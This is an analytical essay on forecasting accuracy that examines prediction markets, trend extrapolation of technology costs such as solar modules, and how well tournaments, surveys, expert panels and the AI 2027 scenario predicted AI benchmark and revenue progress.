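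The three lists printed before the result contained 14 different names. Fourteen names drawn at random from 133 would include the winner about one time in ten, so this success could easily be luck. The researchers never stated any probabilities, but if a reader had given the 14 names equal chances, each would have had 7%, about six times Polymarket's price for Prevost. Someone who had trusted the lists and the market equally should afterwards have favoured the lists by six to one, which is a real shift but far from proof.

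The result is even weaker evidence that the market was badly calibrated. The prices Soda and colleagues report for the other 11 cardinals add up to 90.7%. If the prices of all the candidates summed to 100%, traders left 9.3% for Prevost and everyone else, so they should have expected someone outside those 11 to win about one conclave in eleven. Telling an 80% forecaster from a 65% one requires 63 outcomes, which would take nearly 900 years to collect at one conclave every 14 years.

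Nate Silver argues in Silver Bulletin's *Why didn't anyone predict the American pope?* that prediction markets and the conventional wisdom can become a feedback loop. Traders who know nothing about the cardinals read the commentators' lists, the commentators read the odds, and each seems to confirm the other. Polymarket's prices followed the cardinals' fame and hardly reflected the Vatican committee seats of Robert Prevost, who became pope, although those seats were public. Traders could not easily have known beforehand to look at committees, because many facts about each cardinal were public and no record showed which of them mattered.

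### Markets on influenza

Disease markets can draw on private knowledge that the conclave market lacked. Doctors, nurses and pharmacists see patients before official statistics appear, so each knows a little that the others don't. In a pilot study described in 2007 by Philip Polgreen, Forrest Nelson and George Neumann of the University of Iowa, Iowa health workers traded contracts on how widespread seasonal influenza would be in the state. The results suggested that prices could predict flu activity accurately two to four weeks ahead.

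But seasonal flu returns every winter, so the traders also had years of experience with its usual course. In a new epidemic, health workers would still see cases early, but, like the epidemic models, they could probably forecast reliably only a week or two ahead.

Contracts would also be harder to settle. A contract has to pay out on something officials publish, such as reported cases, which depend on testing as well as infection. A trader who judged the spread of COVID-19 correctly in March 2020 could still have lost money by misjudging how fast testing would expand.

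### Contracts that settle years away

Even traders who are certain of the answer may not correct a price if they have to wait years for their money. Suppose that "yes" on an impossible event five years away trades at 5 cents. A trader who knows that it is impossible can buy "no" for 95 cents and will certainly receive $1. Her yearly return is

(1/0.95)^(1/5) − 1 = 1.03%.

A trader who thinks a market's 5% forecast is too high can buy "no" for 95 cents and collect $1 if she is right. But if the market takes five years to settle and a savings account pays 4% a year, her 95 cents would grow to $1.16 in the account. She has no reason to buy "no", so the false 5% can persist.

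A "no" share on an impossible event pays $1 when the market settles. If that is T years away and the interest rate is r, the share is worth 1/(1 + r)^T dollars today. Traders who know the event is impossible will therefore not bet against it when "yes" costs 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T dollars or less.

| Years to settlement | Yearly return on "no" at 95 cents | Highest false "yes" price that survives at 4% interest |
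|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 3.8 cents |
| 2 | 2.6% | 7.5 cents |
| 5 | 1.0% | 17.8 cents |
| 10 | 0.5% | 32.4 cents |

Contracts on more likely events have a similar problem. If an event five years away has a 50% chance, "yes" and "no" are each worth 41 cents today because traders must wait for the payout. Traders therefore can't profit by correcting a "yes" price between 41 and 59 cents. That range is centred on the correct probability, but for an impossible event it runs from 0 to 17.8 cents, so any error makes the price too high.

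Correcting an inflated price on a long shot also takes far more money than inflating it. At 5 cents, $1,000 buys 20,000 "yes" contracts, and the traders on the other side have to lock up $19,000 until settlement.

The wait for a payout matters much less over a few months. The Taiwan contract at 6 cents had three and a half months to run, so buying "no" at 94 cents would have returned more than 20% a year if no invasion came, and none did. Traders who thought 6 cents was too high therefore had a good reason to push the price down. Even so, adjusting that price by Le's slope for political contracts more than a month out would give a probability of a little under 1%.

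An exchange can remove most of the problem by paying interest on the money tied up in contracts. If it paid the same 4% as the savings account, "no" at 95 cents would earn about 5% a year. The extra 1% would still have to make up for the risk that the exchange fails within five years or settles the contract in an unexpected way.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found some evidence that tied-up money isn't the main cause of the long-shot bias seen so far. Polymarket lets traders in some groups of contracts use the same cash to back several bets, and buyers of long shots lost no less in those groups. But their data cover trades from November 2022 to March 2026, and Le's cover July 2021 to December 2025. Both periods are shorter than five years, so neither study can show how accurate prices are five years before settlement.

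## How far ahead can a short technology trend be extended?

Questions about new technologies often reach ten or twenty years ahead, where market prices are least reliable. But a new technology may have a few years of measured costs that forecasters can extend, usually by assuming that cost falls steadily either over time or as more units are made.

### Time or production

Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, which Gordon Moore of Intel expected to double every two years. Forecasters now use the name for any cost that falls by a steady percentage each year. Wright's law is older. According to Our World in Data, the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright found in 1936 that each doubling of cumulative production, the number of units ever made, brings the same percentage fall in cost.

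For solar panels, the two laws give almost exactly the same forecast as long as cumulative production keeps growing at its past rate. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, used 41 years of data and measured changes in logarithms, which are close to percentages when changes are small. The price fell by 0.121 a year while cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year. Each unit of growth in production came with a fall of 0.380 in price, or 23% for each doubling. Multiplying 0.380 by 0.318 gives 0.121, the yearly fall in price.

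Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts when the growth rate of production changes. If production grew only half as fast for the next ten years, the forecast price would still be 30% of its present level under Moore's law, but 55% under Wright's law.

Lafond and colleagues tested both laws on 51 technologies and found Wright's only slightly more accurate, even though they based its forecasts on the true figures for future production, which a real forecaster would not have. The laws perform similarly because production of most goods grows at a fairly steady rate, and cumulative production smooths out the remaining yearly variation.

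The choice between Moore's law and Wright's law matters more to a government that wants to know whether subsidising production would make a technology cheaper. Moore's law can't be used to predict this, and Wright's law can only if production causes the fall in cost. Falling costs probably cause some of the growth in production, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper.

### How the error grows

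Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large an error to expect from a Moore's law forecast. They assume that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The forecaster estimates the trend by averaging the last m yearly changes, then extends it τ years ahead.

The error has two parts. Each future year adds a new shock with variance K², which comes to τ × K² after τ years. The estimated trend is also slightly wrong, with a variance of K²/m. The forecaster repeats that same mistake every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. The total variance is

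K² × (τ + τ²/m).

Suppose a forecaster has five past yearly changes and looks ten years ahead. In units of the variance of one year's shock, future shocks add 10 to the variance of the forecast error, and error in the estimated trend adds 10²/5 = 20, for a total of 30. With an unlimited record, the total would be 10. The width of the forecast range is proportional to the square root of this total, so the short record makes the range √3, or about 1.7, times as wide.

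In general the range is √(1 + τ/m) times as wide as it would be with an unlimited record.

| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 10 past changes | 20 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 times as wide | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

When a forecast looks as far ahead as the record goes back, the shortness of the record and future shocks contribute equally to the error. Further ahead, the short record contributes more. A forecaster with six years of costs, and so five yearly changes, should be wary of going much beyond five years, though there is no sharp limit.

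The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few changes. With five changes, a 95% range must extend 2.78 estimated standard deviations on each side instead of the usual 1.96. Together with the factor of 1.7, this makes the range about two and a half times as wide as it would be with an unlimited record.

Technologies that improve quickly also tend to have larger shocks. The table applies the formula to Farmer and Lafond's estimates for four technologies, assuming five past changes and a forecast ten years ahead. A typical error is one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale, so it is given as a factor that multiplies or divides the forecast.

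| Technology | Cost after ten years, as a share of today's | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 0.7% | a factor of 3.7 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 1.1% | 8 |
| Solar modules | 37% | 2.3 |
| Danish wind turbines | 67% | 1.3 |

The forecast for memory chips has by far the largest error, but it is still useful. If the cost were eight times higher than forecast, it would still have fallen by about 91%. For solar modules, an error of one standard deviation is enough to cancel most of the forecast fall in cost.

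### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, or forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. They used six years of cost data each time and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy.

Many of the forecasts use overlapping years, so the number of independent forecasts is much smaller. By my count of the possible start dates, the 79-year series for American milk supplies about a fifth of the forecasts. The results changed little when Farmer and Lafond gave every technology equal weight.

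The errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond attribute this to part of each year's shock carrying over into the next year, and they got the best match when 63% carried over. In the example with five past changes and a ten-year horizon, their approximate formula for this carry-over raises the 30 to about 51, which makes the range another 30% wider.

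The 63% is somewhat suspect because the researchers chose it to match the errors they were explaining. When they estimated the carry-over directly from each technology's costs, the average was only about 25%, which made the forecast ranges too narrow. The higher figure probably also compensates for other faults in the model, such as not allowing for changing trends. It gives ranges of about the right width for these technologies, but it may not suit others. The researchers also used the same figure for every technology, because the individual series were too short for reliable separate estimates.

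Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Extending the trend gives a price of about 15 cents in 2030, with a 95% range from roughly 2 cents to $1.20. Farmer and Lafond put the chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%, compared with about 1% without the correction. They had 33 yearly changes in their data. If they had found the same trend and the same shocks in only five, the chance would have been about 19%.

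Data on the other technologies showed how wide the range of the solar forecast should be, but did not change its middle. A forecaster in a young democracy can use polling errors from abroad in the same way.

Forecasts became more accurate as Farmer and Lafond based each one on more past cost changes, going from 4 to 16, the most they could use without losing more than two thirds of the technologies. If trends often changed abruptly, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. At horizons beyond 11 years, costs fell somewhat more slowly than forecast, though few technologies had enough data to test this.

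### Trends against experts

Experts might do better than a rule that only extends a line, since they know about factories under construction and laboratory results. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested this on six energy technologies: nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which use electricity to make hydrogen. The study compared expert surveys with four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws, starting from various past years, and scored all the forecasts against 2019 costs.

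Each forecast gave a 90% range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The trend models' ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account by CMCC, the Italian climate research centre where one of the researchers worked. For 2030 costs, which nobody can check yet, the experts again generally gave narrower ranges than the models.

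Both methods were too pessimistic, with middle estimates above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. If errors were equally likely in either direction, at least five of six would be too high 11% of the time, so this alone is weak evidence of a lasting bias. The six are also not independent, since government support for clean energy pushed down several of the costs at once. The researchers suggest that this kind of structural change probably caused the errors, and say it may not continue.

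The comparison was also limited to technologies with both a cost record and an expert survey, and to horizons of at most ten years. Analysts often turn to experts because a technology has no cost record, and the study did not test how well experts forecast in those cases.

### Scoring older forecasts

Experts have made large errors in both directions when forecasting technology costs. Farmer and Lafond cite a finding that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Ajay Gambhir of Imperial College London compared a variety of 2014 forecasts for offshore wind with what had happened since, and Quartz reports that the cost fell much faster than any of them predicted. Tripling every expert estimate to correct for the nuclear errors would have made the offshore wind forecasts far worse.

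In a 2020 survey, wind experts expected future wind energy costs to be half of what experts had predicted in 2015, according to Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions*. But *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many projections for solar panels and batteries are still too pessimistic.

Extending a trend can fail just as badly. Farmer and Lafond also extended the growth of solar energy, without giving a range, and found that it could supply 20% of energy consumption by 2027. This will be far too high, because solar panels supplied about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. The International Energy Agency had a scenario in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050, which now looks too low. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production is more likely than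 cost to depart from steady exponential growth. This is a problem for Wright's law, which needs a production forecast to forecast cost.

These scores depend on several judgements. A forecast of the "cost of solar" might refer to the module, the installed system or the electricity, and module prices have fallen faster than installation prices. Many databases record prices because companies keep their costs private, so a price war can make a good cost forecast look wrong. Meng and colleagues compared forecasts with the average observed cost, and some expert ranges contained that average even though they did badly overall.

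### When a trend stops

A technology's total cost can't fall below the cost of any part that isn't getting cheaper. In Farmer and Lafond's example, fuel makes up about 40% of the cost of electricity from coal, and the price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. Even if everything else were free, the electricity would still cost about 40% as much as it does now. More efficient power stations would use less coal, but existing ones already turn about a third of its energy into electricity. Doubling their efficiency would only halve the fuel cost, while the cost of solar modules halves in about seven and a half years.

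The cost of building coal plants also changed direction, falling for much of the twentieth century and then starting to rise around 1980. The formula allows for random shocks around a constant trend, but here the trend itself reversed. A share of energy consumption or a score on an AI benchmark has a more obvious limit, since neither can pass 100%.

Trends can speed up too. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has followed Wright's law closely since the start of the space age, but has fallen faster since about 2010. If the weight launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the average since 2010, the cost would drop from about $3,800 today to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 in 2040. The paper also gives a more cautious forecast based on average growth over the past 30 years and a more optimistic one based on the past ten.

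They could defend any of the three. Farmer and Lafond's results favor longer records in general, but a forecaster who thinks 2010 was a real turning point has reason to discard the earlier years. That leaves about 15 years of data for a forecast 15 years ahead, so the range should be about 1.4 times as wide as it would be with an unlimited record, even if the new trend lasts.

### Technologies without a cost record

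The trend method needs at least a few cost measurements, so it cannot be applied to a device that nobody has built. Farmer and Lafond's formula for the average squared error requires at least five years of costs, which give four yearly changes. With fewer, the expected squared error is infinite because the estimate of K is so unreliable.

Extending a trend also requires a unit that keeps its meaning. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is nearly the same product from one decade to the next, but a television's picture may improve greatly while its price holds steady, so a price series would miss most of the progress. Even electricity has changed, since some of the rise in the cost of coal and nuclear power came from making them cleaner and safer.

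Forecasters can instead borrow a rate of improvement from similar technologies. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They ask experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation has to be customised, because experts can judge these more reliably than future costs. They then estimate that each doubling of production will cut costs by as much as it did for earlier technologies with similar ratings.

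Sievert and colleagues tested the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. The forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. That is a good result, but the test covered only three technologies, and a wide enough range will overlap with almost any cost. The experts may also have known how cheap solar panels had become when they judged how simple they were.

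Even when forecasters agree on a learning rate, they must decide whose production counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that this choice can change cost forecasts for electrolysis plants considerably. Suppose that costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, and that one type of cell makes up a tenth of all cells ever produced. If that type's total doubles while no other cells are made, its cost falls by 20% when only its own production counts. When all cells count, its cost falls by only 3%, because total production has risen by just 10%.

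### Which technologies are comparable

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, gas pipelines, sugar and maize, because their costs had not clearly fallen. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they chose which to drop using each technology's whole record, including years that the hindcasts treated as the future. Someone with six years of data would not have known which technologies would be dropped.

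The error formula may also hold for the 13 omitted technologies, since it does not require costs to fall. Omitting them matters more to a forecaster who wants to know whether a new technology will get cheaper at all. One in five of the original technologies did not clearly get cheaper, and the true share is probably higher. The researchers used whatever data they could find, and Lafond and colleagues point out that much of it comes from published studies of experience curves, which people rarely publish for products that did not improve. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they removed half of the 53 technologies at random, but that can't correct for technologies that were never in the database.

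Nuclear power and solar panels show how much the choice of comparison can matter. The first commercial nuclear power plant opened in 1956, and solar panels had their first practical use on a satellite in 1958. A forecaster at the time could reasonably have put both in one reference class, new ways of generating electricity. The cost of nuclear electricity has since doubled or tripled, while the price of solar modules had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 by 2013.

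Sievert and colleagues' ratings would now differ for solar panels and nuclear plants, since manufacturers mass-produce the panels and builders adapt each plant to its site. But researchers learned that these features matter partly by watching what happened to such technologies.

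## Which methods have forecast measurable AI progress well?

Forecasters of AI progress have more data than forecasters of nuclear power had in 1956. Researchers test every leading AI model on benchmarks, which are sets of problems with known answers. METR, a research group, measures how long a task the models can complete, and analysts track the revenue of the companies that sell them. The data go back only a few years, but people have forecast these measures in organised contests since 2021, and enough of the outcomes are now known to compare forecasting methods.

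### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and debate. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Many of the 172 questions concern the distant future, but the institute reports that 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

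Four of the resolved outcomes concern AI. The probabilities below, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are those each group had given to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
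| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave every outcome at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. The four outcomes are far from independent, because all of them reflect faster progress in language models than either group expected. If they count as a single surprise, someone who had trusted both groups equally should afterwards have favoured the experts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Treating them as independent would raise the odds to about 65 to 1.

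The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Plants that take carbon dioxide straight from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Over all 38 questions, the two groups did about equally well. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, not a significant difference, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

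Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

Those results combine all the subjects. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate, so the evidence for extrapolating AI trends has to come from AI forecasts.

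From 2021 to 2023, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores in a contest that included the MATH benchmark. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the scores on such benchmarks were in "the far right tail" of what both AI experts and superforecasters had predicted. The best-calibrated forecasts came from Steinhardt and from the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Superforecasters on another site, Hypermind, underestimated the scores the most. Machine-learning researchers were better calibrated in the second year, but the superforecasters still underestimated the scores.

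### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 readers of the AI Digest newsletter forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. They were not a representative sample. Nearly three quarters claimed some experience in AI, mostly five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compares their median forecasts with the outcomes in its post *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. Two starting figures appear where OpenAI announced results for its o3 model while the survey was still open.

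| Quantity | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
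| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasts were much better than the tournament's. Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and one was too high. The Cybench forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch suspects that many respondents relied on a sense that the benchmark was hard instead of extending its trend. Some also thought companies would be reluctant to publish strong hacking results.

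The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. About half of that error, measured in ratios, probably came from a stale starting figure. The survey showed respondents a total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. The rest came from underestimating growth. Respondents expected revenue to grow to 3.4 times the figure they saw, and it grew to 4.8 times the true one. Many wrote that they were assuming revenue would double or triple each year, but even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

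Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later. But the group as a whole followed AI closely and believed in fast progress, so its forecasts may have been accurate partly because progress was fast that year. In a slower year, the same people would probably have predicted too much progress.

### The monthly expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, now runs a survey described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Each month 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere forecast quantities precise enough to check, as do about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The institute plans to continue the survey until 2028. The superforecasters earned the title on geopolitical questions, either by finishing in the top 2% of a tournament run by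 an American intelligence research agency or in Good Judgment's tournaments, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

Several of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 came true, or nearly did, within weeks or months. The table draws on the institute's reports and on a comparison by Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025.

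| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard problems (competitive programming) | Median expert: 14% in 2026 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest task completed with 80% success | Median expert: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
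| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion in July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that the FrontierMath forecast of 32% was more optimistic than most of the panel's forecasts. AI Digest readers had forecast 40% for a date a year earlier, and they made their forecast at least seven months before the panel did. The carefully chosen specialists therefore did worse on this question than the newsletter's volunteers.

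The programming forecast failed even faster. The experts' median forecast for the end of 2030 was 33%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score just after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. Individual forecasts varied widely, though, and a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

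However, the hard problem set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, a score of 33% with a standard error of 12 percentage points. When the panel answered, the four best models had solved one problem each, and together they had solved three different problems. Going from three problems to five is a smaller advance for the field as a whole than the jump from 7% to 33% suggests.

### How long a task

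METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes a human expert. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel forecast the horizon at an 80% success rate. The best model's horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

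An analyst who simply extended the recent trend would have done better. To go from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in the 8.4 months to the end of December, the horizon would have to double every seven months. On 2 April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had estimated that it was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. Continuing at that rate gives

1.5 × 2^(8.4/4.5) = 5.5 hours and 1.5 × 2^(8.4/4) = 6.4 hours.

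Todd forecast 6 hours, with a range of about 5 to 9, and judged in October that this was on track. Even the slower doubling time of 5.5 months that Kokotajlo and colleagues had used before April would have given 4.3 hours.

The panel's forecasts of when a model will complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success look less accurate. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. Starting from the Mythos result, a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months would bring the horizon to eight hours around November 2026. If the horizon grew only a third as fast, it would still reach eight hours in late 2027. The superforecasters expected this milestone sooner than the experts did, so the pattern of the 2022 tournament may be fading as superforecasters gain experience with AI.

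### How far to trust Todd's comparison

Todd concludes that over the past 18 months superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders were too optimistic. Todd is one of the forecasters compared and chose which forecasts to show. Todd had also argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and a finding that AI has moved faster than people expected suits that argument.

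Todd judges his own forecasts fairly harshly, though. Of the March 2025 article's figures for the end of 2026, about three were on track, while three or four predicted progress that was too slow. Of five formal forecasts made on the panel, three were inside the stated ranges or still could be, and the other two, on FrontierMath and programming, were much too low. If the ranges were meant to hold 80% of outcomes, two misses in five would not be unusual. The institute's own reports confirm the programming miss and the time-horizon forecasts, the parts of the comparison that most need an outside check.

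The forecasters did better on the economy. Most of them, Todd included, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. National output and employment change slowly, and the no-change rule did well on such quantities in the 2022 tournament, so these correct forecasts are little evidence of who understands AI. They are still a reason not to assume that fast progress on benchmarks will appear in national statistics on the same schedule. The AI Digest's readers overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

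### A scenario and its pace

The best-known forecast of fast AI progress is *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025. It leads to superhuman AI in 2027 and gives many figures along the way. The forecasters described 2027 as the most likely year, but their medians were later because they thought a long delay was more likely than a much earlier arrival.

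A scenario has no probabilities to score, so two members of the AI 2027 team graded its speed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) gave each quantity a pace, where 1 means it moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had OpenAI's valuation rising from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, but it reached $500 billion in October, so the rise took roughly twice as long or more. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65% of the scenario's. In July they said it was more like 75%, and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put it at 70% to 90%.

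If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, an event that the scenario places 20 months after publication arrives after 31 months. At 75%, it arrives after 27 months. This error of seven to eleven months is small compared with the panel's error on FrontierMath, where Todd's forecast of 97% for 2030 was more than three years late.

The single figure conceals very different results:

- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had the best score going from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, and it reached only 74.5%.
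- OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the $18 billion in the scenario. By September 2026, Todd notes, the scenario's largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.
- METR's 80% time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of the trajectory that the team had meant to publish, but at 0.66 times the pace of the one on their graph, which contained an error.

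Readers in 2025 saw the graph with the error, so 0.66 is the fairer grade. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but the team preferred the lower figure, which averages over categories. That choice makes their grading of their own work more credible.

In February Lifland and Kokotajlo found that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario had supposed, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the effect in early 2025. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario. They used a METR estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. The five-month figure is very uncertain, because METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical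 rate.

### What company leaders said

Todd suggests that when the heads of AI companies expect something in six months, we should expect it in six to 18. Their record looks much worse in *AI Forecast Ledger's* scorecard (2026), from a website that grades prominent public predictions. By September 2026 the site had settled five, and only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 had come true. The other four failed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce, all with deadlines in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, predicted that radiologists would become obsolete.

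The two judgements are compatible. A scorecard with deadlines counts a forecast that comes true nine months late as a miss, just like one that never comes true, while Todd's rule allows for delays. The website also selects what it calls the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. However, Todd derived the rule from the same forecasts that it fits so well, a weakness it shares with the early tests of Cooke's method. The pace of *AI 2027* implies delays of 1.3 to 1.5 times, within Todd's range of one to three.

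### Halfway between two trends

Todd blames many of the low forecasts on uncertainty about which trend to extend. AI capabilities had begun to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Forecasters, including Todd, often predicted progress about halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one.

If a quantity used to double every eight months and has lately doubled every four, it will grow 4-fold over the next 16 months on the old trend and 16-fold on the new one. A forecast of 8-fold growth will be off by a factor of two whichever trend holds, but it avoids the risk of being off by a factor of four. That is reasonable for someone who has to name one number, but the range around it should stretch from 4-fold to 16-fold. Todd's ranges on FrontierMath and programming were too narrow to include what happened.

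Forecasters should also reduce the hedge as evidence arrives. Todd had dropped it by the end of 2025 and reports better results since then. The panel's forecast of task length in spring 2026 still implied a doubling every seven months, although the faster trend was about two years old by then. That looks more like slow updating than caution.

Raising every AI forecast to make up for past underestimates is risky. American pollsters' corrections for past misses may have contributed to their miss in 2026. The AI Digest's readers and *AI 2027* have already overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores, and Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Extending the recent trend is safer than adding a fixed amount, because the forecast then adjusts if progress slows.

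### Scores that stop at 100%

Todd says another mistake was to treat every point on a benchmark as worth the same. A score can't go below 0% or above 100%, and it usually rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest problems remain. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), a paper on predicting missing benchmark scores, describes several ways of transforming scores before fitting a straight line to them. One is to convert them into log odds, as Le did with market prices. Log odds have no upper or lower limit, and they spread out scores near 0% and 100%.

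The odds of a score are the share of problems solved divided by the share failed. A score of 10% has odds of 10/90, or 0.111.

| Change in score | Points gained | Odds multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 2 | 2.04 |
| 10% to 12% | 2 | 1.23 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 2.25 |
| 50% to 69% | 19 | 2.23 |
| 90% to 95% | 5 | 2.11 |

A rise from 2% to 4% is therefore about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, and much larger than one from 10% to 12%. Todd did not fully appreciate this in 2025.

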